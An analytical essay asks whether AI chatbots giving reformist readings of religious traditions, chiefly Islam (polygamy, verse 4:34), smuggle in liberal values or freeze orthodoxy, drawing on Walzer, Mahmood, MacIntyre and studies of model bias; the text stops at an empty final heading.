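# Whether AI-voiced internal critique of a tradition imports liberal or Western values

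## Internal critique and the two worries about an AI that voices it

Internal critique is criticism of a tradition's beliefs or practices by standards the tradition itself accepts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can produce it when a user asks for an answer from within a tradition such as Islam, Catholicism, or Theravada Buddhism. Sometimes the answer is a reformist reading, an interpretation of the tradition's sources that supports changing one of its dominant views or practices. Some critics think such readings present the values of the model's developers, or of its heavily Western training text, as the tradition's own. Others worry instead that chatbots just repeat what the orthodox already say.

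Suppose a Muslim woman whose husband wants a second wife asks a chatbot to answer, as a Muslim scholar would, whether Islam really allows this. The model replies that verse 4:3 of the Quran lets a man marry up to four women only if he can treat them justly, that verse 4:129 tells men they will never manage equal justice between wives, and that the Quran's ideal is therefore monogamy. The Egyptian jurist Muhammad Abduh made a similar argument around 1900, and Tunisia's government used the same reasoning to defend its 1956 ban on polygamy. But the classical schools of law took the first verse to require equal maintenance and equal time, and the second to concern affection, which no one can divide equally, so they saw neither a contradiction between the verses nor a ban on polygamy. The model has given the woman a real Muslim argument without telling her that the classical jurists read the verses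 differently, or why it chose this reading over theirs.

### Criticism from inside and from outside

Philosophers also call internal critique immanent critique and trace it to Hegel and Marx. External critique applies a standard that the tradition may never have accepted. For example, the United Nations committee on discrimination against women declared in 1994 that polygamous marriage contravenes a woman's right to equality, and it did not need to appeal to verse 4:129 of the Quran. Abduh and the committee reach similar conclusions about polygamy from different premises. The fact that liberals welcome a conclusion is therefore weak evidence that it was imported from liberalism.

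The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the best-known defence of internal criticism in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). He preferred the "connected critic", a member of a society who argues with fellow members, in terms they share, about what their own commitments require. This differs from the common picture of a critic who steps back from society and judges it by principles found elsewhere. The book's main contrast is between two biblical prophets. Jonah announces to Nineveh, a foreign city, that it will fall in forty days. He appeals to nothing in Ninevite law or memory, and he does not much care what happens to the city. Amos addresses Israel and accuses his listeners of breaking a covenant they already claim as theirs, by selling the poor for silver while keeping up the festivals. He also condemns foreign nations, but only for atrocities that anyone would recognise,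 and he reserves his detailed charges for his own people.

If a society's shared values endorse the oppression, the connected critic seems to have no shared standard to appeal to. Walzer replies that rulers have to justify themselves to the ruled by claiming to serve everybody, and a critic can then hold them to that claim. This is plausible for traditions with a large literature full of disagreement. But it doesn't guarantee that a critic will find the needed standard in every case, and one determined to find it may invent it.

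A language model is not much like either prophet. Its training text may include more of a tradition's arguments than most believers ever read, so it can write in Amos's vocabulary. But it has no fellow members, and it is not affected if the argument does harm.

### How a model comes to speak for a tradition

Developers build a model in two stages. First they collect an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and have the program predict each next fragment of a word from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragments that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening of a Friday sermon or a secularist pamphlet, it continues in the same manner. It has no single view of polygamy, but the proportions of its training text affect which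 views it produces most often. If that text contains more English articles sympathetic to Abduh than translated manuals of classical law, the model will probably answer a question in English with Abduh's position more often than the classical one.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of good answers. Raters, who may be people or other models, then compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The raters follow the developer's guidelines, so this is where the developer's values enter on purpose. A guideline can change answers about religion without mentioning religion. For example, if raters mark down anything that sounds demeaning to women, a faithful summary of the classical law on polygamy might lose points even when the user asked for one.

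After both stages, a model can also be steered, meaning that somebody prompts it or trains it further to answer from the standpoint of a given group or tradition. The simplest method is a sentence such as "answer as a Hanafi jurist", typed by the user or placed by a company in hidden instructions that precede the conversation. Religious organisations can also train a model on their own literature, or build software that looks up approved texts and gives them to the model before it writes. Telling a model to answer as a jurist plainly changes the vocabulary of its answer. It may also change which of several available rulings the model gives, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

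Many researchers measure which way a model leans using the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map draws on the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in around a hundred countries since 1981. Inglehart and Welzel found that answers to many of the questions are correlated, and that two dimensions account for much of the difference between societies. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People toward the traditional end say that God is very important in their lives, take strong pride in their nation, want more respect for authority and reject abortion. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People toward the survival end put economic and physical security first and trust strangers little, while those toward the self-expression end accept homosexuality, sign petitions and report being happier.

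A researcher can put the survey's questions to a model and plot its answers on the map among the countries. When the prompt names no user, group or tradition, the political and cultural values in those answers are the model's default leaning. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, for instance, reported that The Economist's own analysis had found OpenAI's models more secular than respondents in any country. But the map is limited here because each country's position is an average, so a Tunisian feminist and a Tunisian Salafi share one dot, and Islam has no dot. "Liberal" and "Western" also don't correspond to the same region of the map. Japan is among the most secular societies on it, and the United States is more traditional than most of Western Europe.

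### Smuggling

The first worry is more specific than a complaint about liberal answers. Smuggling means presenting as the tradition's own a reading that was chosen because of values from outside it, without saying so. Three things have to be true:

1. Values from outside the tradition selected the reading.
2. The answer misreports how much support the reading has within the tradition.
3. Nobody discloses the selection to the user.

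In the case of the woman's question, if the model had called monogamy the view of a modern reformist minority and had explained how the classical schools read the two verses, the second condition would fail, whatever made the model put the reformists first. If a women's rights group ran the chatbot and stated on its front page that it favours egalitarian readings, the third would fail. If the model misstated the balance of opinion because it had confused two jurists, the error would not come from an outside value. None of the conditions requires intention, so a model can meet all three even if nobody at the company ever thought about polygamy.

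The first condition is the hardest to establish, because outside values can enter an answer in two ways. Developers can introduce them through guidelines and ratings, or the model can learn them from training text, in which some people and languages are far more heavily represented than others. A company can quickly rewrite its guidelines, but making them more even-handed will not add missing sources to the training text, such as Arabic legal manuals that nobody has digitised.

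Some developers look outside the company for values for their AI. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". By May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had met scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, sees a problem that wider consultation does not solve. Asking every faith for its moral principles assumes that each is essentially a set of rules. Keane thinks this assumption fits the scriptural religions, which in practice means the Abrahamic ones, but that other religions lose what matters most to them when reduced to principles.

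Keane's point also applies beyond the meetings. Reformists often take a general principle such as justice from a tradition and use it to criticize a particular practice. This way of arguing may be foreign to adherents who understand their tradition mainly as ritual or obligations to kin, even if the principle itself is entirely their own. In that case, the style of argument is what has been imported, and checking the citations would not reveal it.

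### Freezing

A model that never offered a reformist reading would have the opposite fault, freezing, which means making a tradition's present majority view harder to revise by repeating it and leaving out dissent. If the chatbot had told the woman only that Islamic law allows a man four wives, it would have described the classical schools accurately but left out Abduh and Tunisia. One such answer would have little effect, but many millions of similar answers could lead believers to think that people in their tradition have never disagreed about polygamy.

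Correcting one fault can worsen the other. A developer worried about smuggling can instruct the model to stay with the mainstream, but this adds to the freezing. "Mainstream" is also ambiguous, since a tradition's texts, present authorities and living adherents can all disagree. A developer worried about freezing can instruct the model to bring up dissent, but something then has to determine which dissenters appear, and outside values may again influence that choice.

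### Who holds each worry

Scholars of Islamic law have raised the first worry in detail. Intisar Rabb of Harvard and Mairaj Syed argued in 2025 that the near-absence of Islamic texts from training data hinders reliable answers. Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, followed this up with a small test at ZMO, a research centre in Berlin. Holm put three questions to ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek, Le Chat from the French company Mistral, and Usul.ai, a specialist tool that searches libraries of Islamic texts before it answers. One question was whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country to drink alcohol. ChatGPT answered yes, under certain conditions, while DeepSeek answered no and described the prohibition as universal. Both cited *al-Mughni*, a classical legal work by Ibn Qudama. Le Chat answered that it depends on national law, although the question was about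 Islamic law. Usul.ai answered that non-Muslims generally may not drink but can do so in private.

Usul.ai scored eight points out of nine, DeepSeek six, ChatGPT four and Le Chat two. Each chatbot answered only three questions, once each, so the ranking should carry little weight. The kinds of fault Holm recorded matter more: overgeneralisation, missing dissent among Hanafi jurists, and a saying about China traced to a history of Baghdad. These are good evidence that general chatbots handle Islamic law carelessly, but much weaker evidence that they err in a liberal direction. Even the permissive answer on alcohol has old roots, since Hanafi jurists long treated wine as lawful property for non-Muslims under Muslim rule. ChatGPT's tone struck Holm as apologetic and conciliatory, and it seemed to avoid blunt criticism of religious claims. Holm left open whether that came from the training text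 or from post-training.

A secular critic had noticed the same reluctance two years earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. In March 2023, The Freethinker, a British secularist magazine, complained that ChatGPT produced "only those views on Islam that are acceptable to Muslim orthodoxy". The chatbot listed discrepancies when asked about errors in the Bible, but gave disclaimers when asked about errors in the Quran. It confirmed that Hinduism has a caste system, but called the question of whether Islam is sexist "a complex one". It also favoured the Sunni majority. It wrote respectfully of Abu Bakr, the first caliph, whose rule Shia Muslims do not accept as legitimate, but called the Shia belief that Ali was the first imam "a matter of controversy". When asked about the Ahmadis, it mainly explained why most Muslims refuse to recognise the sect.

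Only part of this complaint is about freezing. Someone who wants a chatbot to call Islam sexist is asking for criticism from outside the tradition. In the Shia and Ahmadi examples, however, the chatbot took one side of a dispute over who speaks for Islam. The evidence comes from one writer's conversations, with no count of how often each answer came up, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

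The Freethinker's explanation has held up better than its examples. Hindus and Christians who attack their own traditions have published freely, so their arguments are in the training text. Blasphemy laws deter Muslims from doing the same, and much of the harsh criticism that remains is on anti-Muslim forums, which developers are likely to filter out. On this account, both the text and the guidelines push a model toward orthodoxy on Islam. The magazine probably overstates the shortage of internal criticism by Muslims, since reformist Muslims in Europe and North America have written a good deal in English. Still, the mechanism is real enough to undermine the assumption that web text always pulls a model toward liberal answers.

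The same article contains an exception. ChatGPT readily called marriage a "fundamental human right" for gay people, but when asked whether Ahmadis have the right to call themselves Muslims, it said the issue was complex. So it gave a liberal answer to one question and deferred to the orthodox on the other. The marriage answer was not smuggling, because ChatGPT gave it in its own voice and did not attribute it to Islam.

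### How many people ask

ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week, according to an OpenAI analysis reported in October by The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, about 45% of them concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Islam therefore accounts for more than 30 million requests a week, which is the largest share but less than half, contrary to the headline. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people are asking about a faith that is not theirs.

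Besides general-purpose chatbots, people consult ones framed as spiritual guides or even deities. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) describes millions of people using these religious chatbots to explore religious moral teachings or confess their moral failings.

Few of the 70 million requests are probably as pointed as the question about a second wife. Some 22 million a week concern the study of religious texts, 16 million concern practices and holidays, and a similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. OpenAI wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", and that people use ChatGPT to understand difficult passages and find commentaries from scholars within their tradition. But a difficult passage usually has several commentaries, so a model that fetches one of them has chosen among the tradition's views, whether or not it rules on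 which is right.

According to OpenAI's published shares, the five named religions account for 86% of the requests, which leaves nearly ten million a week for everything else. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked how the company recognises and counts questions about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft.

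## How to tell an imported reading from one a tradition already supports

Liberal approval of a reading, such as the Islamic case for monogamy, is not enough to show that the reading was imported. The best published argument that reformist readings are imported predates chatbots and concerns an American plan to change how Muslims read the Quran.

### The import charge

In 2003 the White House National Security Council set up Muslim World Outreach, a programme with as much as $1.3 billion to spend on "transforming Islam from within". That year the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published Cheryl Benard's strategy paper *Civil Democratic Islam* (2003). Benard divided Muslims into fundamentalists, traditionalists, modernists and secularists, and advised Western governments to "support the modernists first", for example by subsidising their books, getting their views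 into Islamic schools and giving them a public platform. She distinguished the groups by their views on "marker issues" such as polygamy, the headscarf and whether a husband may hit his wife.

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood attacked both projects in *Secularism, Hermeneutics, and Empire* (2006). On her account, the American strategists thought the trouble came more from interpretation than from militancy. They supposed that Muslims who took the Quran as God's literal words and followed its rituals closely would accept authority with few questions, which would make them easy for extremists to recruit. The strategists therefore wanted Muslims to read the Quran differently.

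Some Muslim intellectuals already did. The Egyptian scholar Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd argued that the revelation became a human text once it entered the Arabic of the seventh century, and that readers can reach its meaning only through the language and history of that society. The Iranian philosopher Abdolkarim Soroush separates religion, which is divine and fixed, from religious knowledge, which people produce and can get wrong. Mahmood's case against them goes roughly like this:

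1. Any method of reading scripture rests on assumptions about what scripture is and what believers do with it.
2. The reformers assume that the Quran is a historical document, that rituals are symbols of something inward, and that an educated person can reinterpret both as times change.
3. American planners assumed the same things, which come from a secular liberal history that runs back through Kant to the Protestant Reformation.
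4. A Muslim who accepts these assumptions will tend to arrive at a religion that suits liberal government, because the method has already excluded the alternatives.

In *Secular imperatives?* (2008), a reply to a critic, Mahmood agreed that the reformers opposed American policy and did not see themselves as serving it. She was interested in the assumptions about knowledge, history and language that they still shared with the State Department. The charge of importing liberal values can therefore apply even to a reformer who is sincere, learned and hostile to Washington.

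The philosopher Yolande Jansen (2011), in *Postsecularism, piety and fanaticism*, summarises what Mahmood thought the method leaves out. Mahmood had spent time with women in Cairo's mosque movement, who studied the Quran for guidance on daily life, neither as historians of the text nor as literalists. They took part in what the anthropologist Talal Asad calls a discursive tradition, in which people learn from earlier generations how to argue, worship and behave, and change the practice as they pass it on. For them the veil was a religious duty, and wearing it was part of how a woman became modest.

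Suppose a student asks a chatbot why Muslim women cover their hair, and it replies that the headscarf is a symbol of identity and faith. That answer isn't reformist, and many Muslims would accept it. But calling the headscarf a symbol implies that another symbol could replace it, which isn't true of a duty. If Mahmood is right, the chatbot has framed the discussion in liberal terms before anyone has proposed a reform, and checking its quotations wouldn't reveal this.

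In *Questioning Liberalism, Too*, Mahmood objected that in work like the jurist Khaled Abou El Fadl's essay on Islam and democracy, Islam always has to prove itself compatible with liberal ideals, while almost nobody reverses the question. Her counterexample was the Ottoman Empire, which ranked non-Muslims below Muslims but let their communities keep their own legal systems. She did not think this arrangement was morally superior, but she thought it might make people ask whether tolerance has to concern individuals at all. A tester could check for this imbalance by asking a chatbot for Islamic criticisms of liberal tolerance as often as for liberal-friendly readings of Islam, then comparing the quality of the answers. If the criticisms were consistently thin, that would be better evidence that the chatbot imports liberal values than any single reformist answer.

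### What agreement with Washington proves

The reformers' views match RAND's partly because Benard looked for allies among people who had already published and picked the ones who agreed with her. The influence she proposed would have come afterwards, through subsidies and platforms that made some existing Muslim arguments much easier to find than others. A company that trains a chatbot could have a similar effect, since its raters can reward a reading they didn't invent.

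Stathis Gourgouris, a professor of comparative literature at Columbia University, defended the reformers more angrily. In *Anti-secularist failures* (2008) he asked whether anyone really needs RAND to learn that the Quran is a human text. He wrote that treating Muslim thinkers as the echo of an American think tank was "an act of extraordinary arrogance". This is a fair defence of their independence but a much weaker defence of their method, because Gourgouris also took it as obvious that a divine text is one that certain people have agreed to call divine. Most Muslims would reject that assumption, and it is close to the one Mahmood objected to.

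Jansen's reply is more damaging because she looks at what Abu Zayd was arguing against. Abu Zayd criticised the principle of divine sovereignty, arguing that in practice it gives sovereignty to religious men with their own biases. Mahmood treated this as secular reason asserting itself over faith. But the Islamist writers Abu'l-A'la Mawdudi and Sayyid Qutb developed the principle in the twentieth century, in competition with the modern state's claim to be sovereign, so it is not a traditional Islamic notion. Abu Zayd, the supposed importer, drew on the older ideas of the Mu'tazila, theologians of the eighth and ninth centuries who held that God created the Quran in time.

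Of the three professors who assessed Abu Zayd for promotion, only Abd al-Sabur Shahin rejected him. Shahin, a partner in an Islamic banking project that Abu Zayd had criticised, then accused him of apostasy in a sermon. An Egyptian court later annulled Abu Zayd's marriage on the ground that he had left Islam, and he stayed in exile in the Netherlands.

In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), the philosopher Uma Narayan responds to people in India who had called her feminism Western. She says she learned it at home, from watching her mother's unhappiness in a household run by in-laws, well before she read any feminist theory. She also observes that people apply the label selectively, to changes they oppose. Hindu nationalists broadcast on television without any sense of betraying their culture, and middle-class families came to accept college and later marriages for their daughters. On this view,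 calling a reform Western is part of an argument among Indians, and an outsider who repeats the label takes a side in it.

An engineer who filtered reformist readings out of a chatbot because they seemed Western would be doing just that. Still, calling a reading Western can be accurate even when someone gains by it. Shahin's motives, like Benard's approval, are little evidence about Abu Zayd's theology.

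### Borrowed ideas

Even if Mahmood is right about where the reformers' method came from, it doesn't follow that the method is unsound or that Muslims can't make it their own. Philosophers call that inference the genetic fallacy, and the history of religion has many counterexamples to it.

The usual example of an imported reading that a tradition later accepted is Thomas Aquinas's use of Aristotle. In 1210 a church council in Paris forbade lectures on the natural philosophy of Aristotle, a pagan whose works were reaching Latin Europe partly through Arabic translations and Muslim commentators. Later that century Aquinas used Aristotle's accounts of causation, the soul and virtue to rebuild Christian theology. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, several of them close to positions Aquinas had held. The Church made Aquinas a saint in 1323,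 and in 1879 Pope Leo XIII told Catholic schools to use his philosophy as the model for their teaching.

Liberalism has mixed origins too. In *Democracy and Conflict*, another reply to Abou El Fadl, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron noted that Western ideas about individual rights and consultative government had to develop under scriptural authority and theocratic rule. He found it remarkable that religious ideas and church practices energised them. A Muslim who borrows the idea of a right from Europe is therefore borrowing an idea that Christians developed partly by arguing over their own scripture.

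These examples show that a borrowed idea can be sound, but they don't justify hiding where it came from. Presenting an imported idea as the tradition's own is misattribution, even when the idea is true. Aquinas, by contrast, constantly cited Aristotle as "the Philosopher", so any reader could see where the pagan argument stopped and the Christian one began.

In *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions* (1987), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen dispute the premise that traditions are sealed. They complain that Western and Indian scholars alike present Indian thought as mystical and treat everything else as an aberration. Yet the Carvaka school was atheist, materialist and rather hedonistic, and a fourteenth-century survey of all the philosophies devoted its whole first chapter to a sympathetic account of it. The Buddha preached an agnostic religion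 and gave reasons for it. A model that learned about India from the standard summaries could easily mistake an Indian sceptic for a Westerner.

Like Walzer, Nussbaum and Sen want criticism of a tradition to be internal. They also want it to be genuinely critical and immersed, meaning that the critic understands the way of life from experience, including its emotions, rather than judging from a distance. Their model is Aristotle, who began with people's existing beliefs, worked through the conflicts among them, and tried to keep the greatest number and the most basic. Greeks often said that honour was the main end of life. Aristotle pointed out that they did not prize honour won by bad deeds or given by mistake, so they valued excellent action more deeply. His argument described Greek values accurately while criticising what Greeks said about them.

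Their most useful claim for this dispute is that what one culture knows about another is part of its own internal reality, so criticism that draws on this knowledge can still be internal. Iranians who criticise the position of women in Iran may refer to women's freedom elsewhere just as properly as to women's position in Iran's past. But the challenge must come from within, through people's own response to what they have learned. A chatbot's argument is therefore only material for internal criticism until someone within the culture takes it up, as an Iranian woman does when she reads it and raises it with her family.

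This makes the boundary very porous, perhaps too porous. Nussbaum and Sen also admit that their procedure depends on values it doesn't test. It assumes a commitment to consistency and rational argument, and they say that toleration and the protection of diverse choices would have to be added. Their defense of consistency, that no kind of criticism works without it, is decent. Toleration is harder to defend, because if a critic needs a liberal value to run the procedure, Mahmood could fairly say that the procedure itself imports that value.

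### MacIntyre's test

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre set out a test for new ideas in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). MacIntyre, a Catholic convert, thought that all reasoning about justice takes place inside some tradition, and he disliked liberalism, so there is less reason to suspect his test of favouring liberal results.

A tradition of enquiry begins, on his account, with texts and authorities that nobody questions. In time people find contradictions in them, or face circumstances for which they have no answer, and they revise their beliefs. Usually this works. Sometimes the tradition's methods stop producing progress, the same disputes go round without resolution, and each attempted repair exposes more incoherence. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. A new idea, whether home-grown or borrowed, resolves the crisis if it meets three requirements:

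1. It solves the problems that had defeated the tradition, coherently and by standards the tradition can recognise.
2. It explains what had made the tradition sterile or incoherent before the new idea arrived.
3. It does both while preserving some fundamental continuity with the shared beliefs that had defined the tradition until then.

Continuity does not require that a new idea be deducible from a tradition's old beliefs. MacIntyre did not expect this, since people would hardly have lacked an idea they could deduce. In a passage that Moosa (2003) quotes, the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal similarly gave modern Muslims the task of rethinking the whole system of Islam "without completely breaking with the past".

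A tradition can also lose to a rival. Its members may find that the rival's ideas solve their problem and explain why their own tradition failed to solve it, but that accepting those ideas means giving up the beliefs that defined their tradition. MacIntyre thought that honest members should then admit defeat. Adopting the rival's ideas may be rational in such a case, but it would be wrong to call the result a development of the old tradition.

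Aquinas does well on the test. Aristotle's science explained much of nature that Christians could not, and contradicted them on points such as whether the world had a beginning. Aquinas gave Christians a way to use that science, showed where earlier theologians had lacked the concepts they needed, and kept the creed. But the Church took generations to reach that verdict, and its members disagreed throughout, as Catholics did again over religious liberty in the twentieth century.

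Another weakness of the test is that someone must first decide whether there is a crisis. The people who benefit from a practice can deny that it poses a problem, and they are often the people who decide the tradition's standards.

### The test on verse 4:34

Verse 4:34 of the Quran concerns wives from whom husbands fear *nushuz*, which translators render as disobedience, rebellion or ill conduct. In the translation Benard used, husbands should "admonish them and send them to beds apart and beat them". The Arabic verb translated as "beat" is *daraba*, which ordinarily means to hit when its object is a person.

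In *Domestic Violence and the Islamic Tradition* (2013), Ayesha Chaudhry, a scholar of Islamic law and gender, traced the verse through Quran commentaries and legal works from the ninth to the nineteenth century. She found no precolonial commentator or jurist who denied that a husband may hit his wife. They disagreed about the limits, including whether he had to try the other two steps first, how hard he could strike and with what, and what he owed if he injured her. Many ruled out any blow that caused serious harm, and some suggested a folded handkerchief or a tooth-stick. Shafi'i jurists advised husbands not to hit their wives at all, though they still classed it as permitted. Chaudhry argues that these scholars pictured a hierarchy with God above men and men above women, so they did not see a husband's duty to discipline his wife as an injustice that needed explaining.

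Modern Muslims disagree far more widely. Chaudhry sorts them into four groups. Traditionalists uphold a husband's right to hit his wife. Neo-traditionalists uphold it too, but restrict it so much that the blow is almost symbolic. Progressives hold that husbands have no such right and look for support among the older authorities. Reformists also reject the right, but are willing to do so without that support.

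MacIntyre's test requires a problem that the tradition itself recognises, and a defender of the classical position can fairly say that for a thousand years the jurists saw none. But they also passed on some uncomfortable reports. In one, a woman complained to Muhammad that her husband had slapped her, and Muhammad ruled that she could retaliate. When the verse came, he said that he had wanted one thing and God had wanted another. In a second report, Muhammad told men not to hit God's maidservants, relented when a companion complained that wives had grown bold, and then said that the men who hit were not the best of them. The commentators knew about this tension and tolerated it, but many devout Muslims today can't. By Nussbaum and Sen's rule, their reaction counts as internal even if contact with other societies helped to cause it.

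Four modern answers are worth putting through the test separately, because they do very differently on it.

Laleh Bakhtiar's 2007 English translation takes the verb to mean "leave", so the verse tells husbands to go away from their wives and no longer mentions hitting. But the verb generally needs a preposition to carry that sense, and the verse has none. The reading also does badly on MacIntyre's second requirement, because its defenders have to explain how more than a thousand years of Arabic-speaking commentators all misread a common verb. Male bias might explain why the commentators were content with "hit", but it hardly explains why "leave" did not occur to them even as a view to refute.

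The American scholar Amina Wadud argued in *Qur'an and Woman* (1992) that the verse restricted the violence of seventh-century Arabia and never licensed it. This explains quite well why earlier jurists missed the reading, since those who took male authority for granted could have mistaken a limit for a permission. The reading also has respectable precedents, such as Ata ibn Abi Rabah, a Meccan jurist of the early eighth century, who reportedly said that a husband should be angry with a disobedient wife but not hit her. Its weakness is that a limit still permits whatever falls below it. The reading rules out all hitting only if later Muslims are bound to continue the verse's move toward less violence, and few classically trained jurists would grant that.

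**The state may forbid it.** The Tunisian jurist Muhammad al-Tahir ibn Ashur, who died in 1973, accepted that the verse permits hitting. He thought the permission suited communities where people did not regard such a blow as an injury, and he argued that if husbands could not be trusted to stay within the limits, the authorities could ban the practice and punish those who continued. Jurists had long accepted that a ruler may restrict a permitted act to prevent harm. A violent husband faces much the same result as under a secular criminal code, and ibn Ashur reached it without reinterpreting the verse. Of the four positions, his has the most continuity with the tradition, and it leaves the husband's authority over his wife intact in principle.

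A reader may also refuse the verse. In *Inside the Gender Jihad* (2006), Wadud gave up looking for an acceptable meaning after about twenty years and rejected the verse's literal application. This is candid, and it solves the problem for anyone who can accept it. Wadud's grounds are the unity and justice of God, ideas as old as Islam itself. Most jurists would still say that a believer who overrules a verse has abandoned the shared belief that matters most here, and in MacIntyre's terms they would be describing a defeat.

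Benard wrote that the modernists, whom RAND favoured, see no need to struggle with the verse, because the Quran contains material that is no longer relevant, and that they doubt whether the passage is authentic. Very few Muslims of any school would entertain that doubt. This supports Mahmood's argument, because the reading that an American strategist found least troublesome also has the weakest claim of these readings to be Islamic.

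Aysha Hidayatullah wants the egalitarian reading to be true, but in *Feminist Edges of the Qur'an* (2014) she concluded that the Quran may not support equality in the modern sense. She studied the work of Wadud, Asma Barlas and other feminist interpreters, many of whom hold that the Quran is egalitarian and that patriarchal commentators obscured this. The text has passages about mutual care between spouses and passages that rank husbands above wives. A reader needs a standard of equality to call the first kind its real message and the second a misunderstanding, and Hidayatullah suspects that feminist interpreters took that standard from their own time.

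Her doubt deserves more weight than the same remark from an opponent of feminism, because she had every reason to reach the opposite conclusion. It doesn't affect ibn Ashur's argument, which never relied on equality. But it does count against a claim a chatbot could very easily make, that the Quran teaches the full equality of husband and wife and that men later distorted it. Some serious Muslim scholars believe this, but others who share their politics do not, so a Muslim case against wife-beating is better supported than one for modern marital equality. Either verdict could change, as it did for Aquinas, who looked like an importer in 1277.

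### What a reader can check in a single answer

Someone reading a single AI answer cannot wait generations for a test result, but they can immediately check three narrower things.

Textual support comes first because it is the easiest to check. The quoted passages should exist, the translation should not hide a dispute over a word's meaning, and passages that point the other way should appear too. Even this can't be assumed, since Holm's small test of chatbots on Islamic law found a misattributed saying. Textual support is also available to opposing sides. As Reinhart pointed out in the same debate over Abou El Fadl's essay, American abolitionists and defenders of slavery both argued from the Bible. An answer that quotes 4:34 together with Muhammad's remark about the men who hit shows that its conclusion is available to Muslims, but not that it is right or common.

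The next thing to check is the method, meaning the rule used to get from the text to the conclusion. Jurists of many schools accept the rule that a ruler may restrict a permitted act, but the claim that a text's real meaning lies under later distortions is more contested. Rezaei, in *A non-fundamentalist return to origin*, calls this second approach archaeological and describes how some Islamic reformers use it to look for original meanings in the sources. A good answer includes its rule and who accepts it. This partly addresses Mahmood's complaint, because readers can then object to the method.

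The third check is whether the answer accurately reports who holds the reading and how many they are. Exact figures rarely exist, but rough ones are often enough. "No known jurist before the colonial period" and "a minority of modern scholars" are both informative, while "Islam teaches" hides the difference between them. According to the Georgetown research centre's essay *Who Speaks for Islam?* (2026), scholars debate the reformers' work even in the seminaries of Qom and at al-Azhar in Cairo, sometimes only to refute it, but the reformers' audience is still mainly an intellectual elite. Some conservative Muslims distrust the reformers because Western governments have promoted them. An answer can report all this without judging the reading by its popularity, since a reading with few supporters may still be the better one. Nussbaum and Sen thought that preserving whichever values most people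 share was a "mindless and insensitive" way to judge a culture.

An answer could pass all three checks even if the developer's politics shaped which readings it included, and only a comparison of many answers would reveal that. But its user would at least know where the reading stands among Muslims, unlike someone told only that "the verb means to leave." For 4:34, one paragraph is enough to give the verb's ordinary meaning, the classical permission and its limits, the jurists who advised against using it, ibn Ashur's case for a ban, and the newer readings that deny the permission altogether, plainly labeled as modern and disputed. If the user had asked for a Hanafi jurist's opinion, the answer would also identify which of these views Hanafi jurists have held.

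## What values models express when no tradition is named

A chatbot can bring outside values into a religious answer only if it has a default leaning. Most researchers who test for one find that models lean to the left of the American public. But the same models answer far more conservatively when the user claims to be a conservative, so a single set of test answers poorly predicts what a particular user will receive.

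### How researchers measure a leaning

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." The respondent agrees or disagrees with each, strongly or mildly, and the site scores the answers on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

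The site keeps its scoring rules secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting equations to the resulting scores. Eighteen statements count toward the economic score and 43 toward the social one, while a statement about monopolies counts toward neither. A model that always picked the first option, regardless of the statement, would score more than four points from the centre of the social axis, which runs from −10 to +10.

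Other researchers compare a model's answers with those of real people. Suppose the question is whether gun laws should be stricter, the same or looser. Among Democrats, 80% say stricter, 15% the same and 5% looser, while the figures for Republicans are 20%, 45% and 35%. The model answers "stricter". Making the Democrats' answers match the model's would mean moving 15% of them one step and 5% two steps, an average of 0.25 steps per person. For Republicans the average is 1.15 steps. This average is called the Wasserstein distance, and here it is smaller for Democrats, so the model is nearer to them. The comparison shows only which group the model is nearer to, and its answers can still be more uniform than that group's.

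Santurkar and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that leading models' opinions matched those of educated, liberal Americans more closely than those of the general public. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The models consistently leaned toward self-expression values, but their position between traditional and secular values varied widely.

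Open-ended tests are closer to what people do with chatbots. The model writes an essay, a speech or a social media post, and a person or another model judges which side it favours. The result depends on what the judge considers the political middle. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and only xAI's Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. WOAI's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reported that an American test by The Washington Post found that leading models consistently favoured left-leaning arguments. The two tests used different tasks, so their results may not conflict. A text in favour of public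 health care could also easily count as centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

### The same questions from different askers

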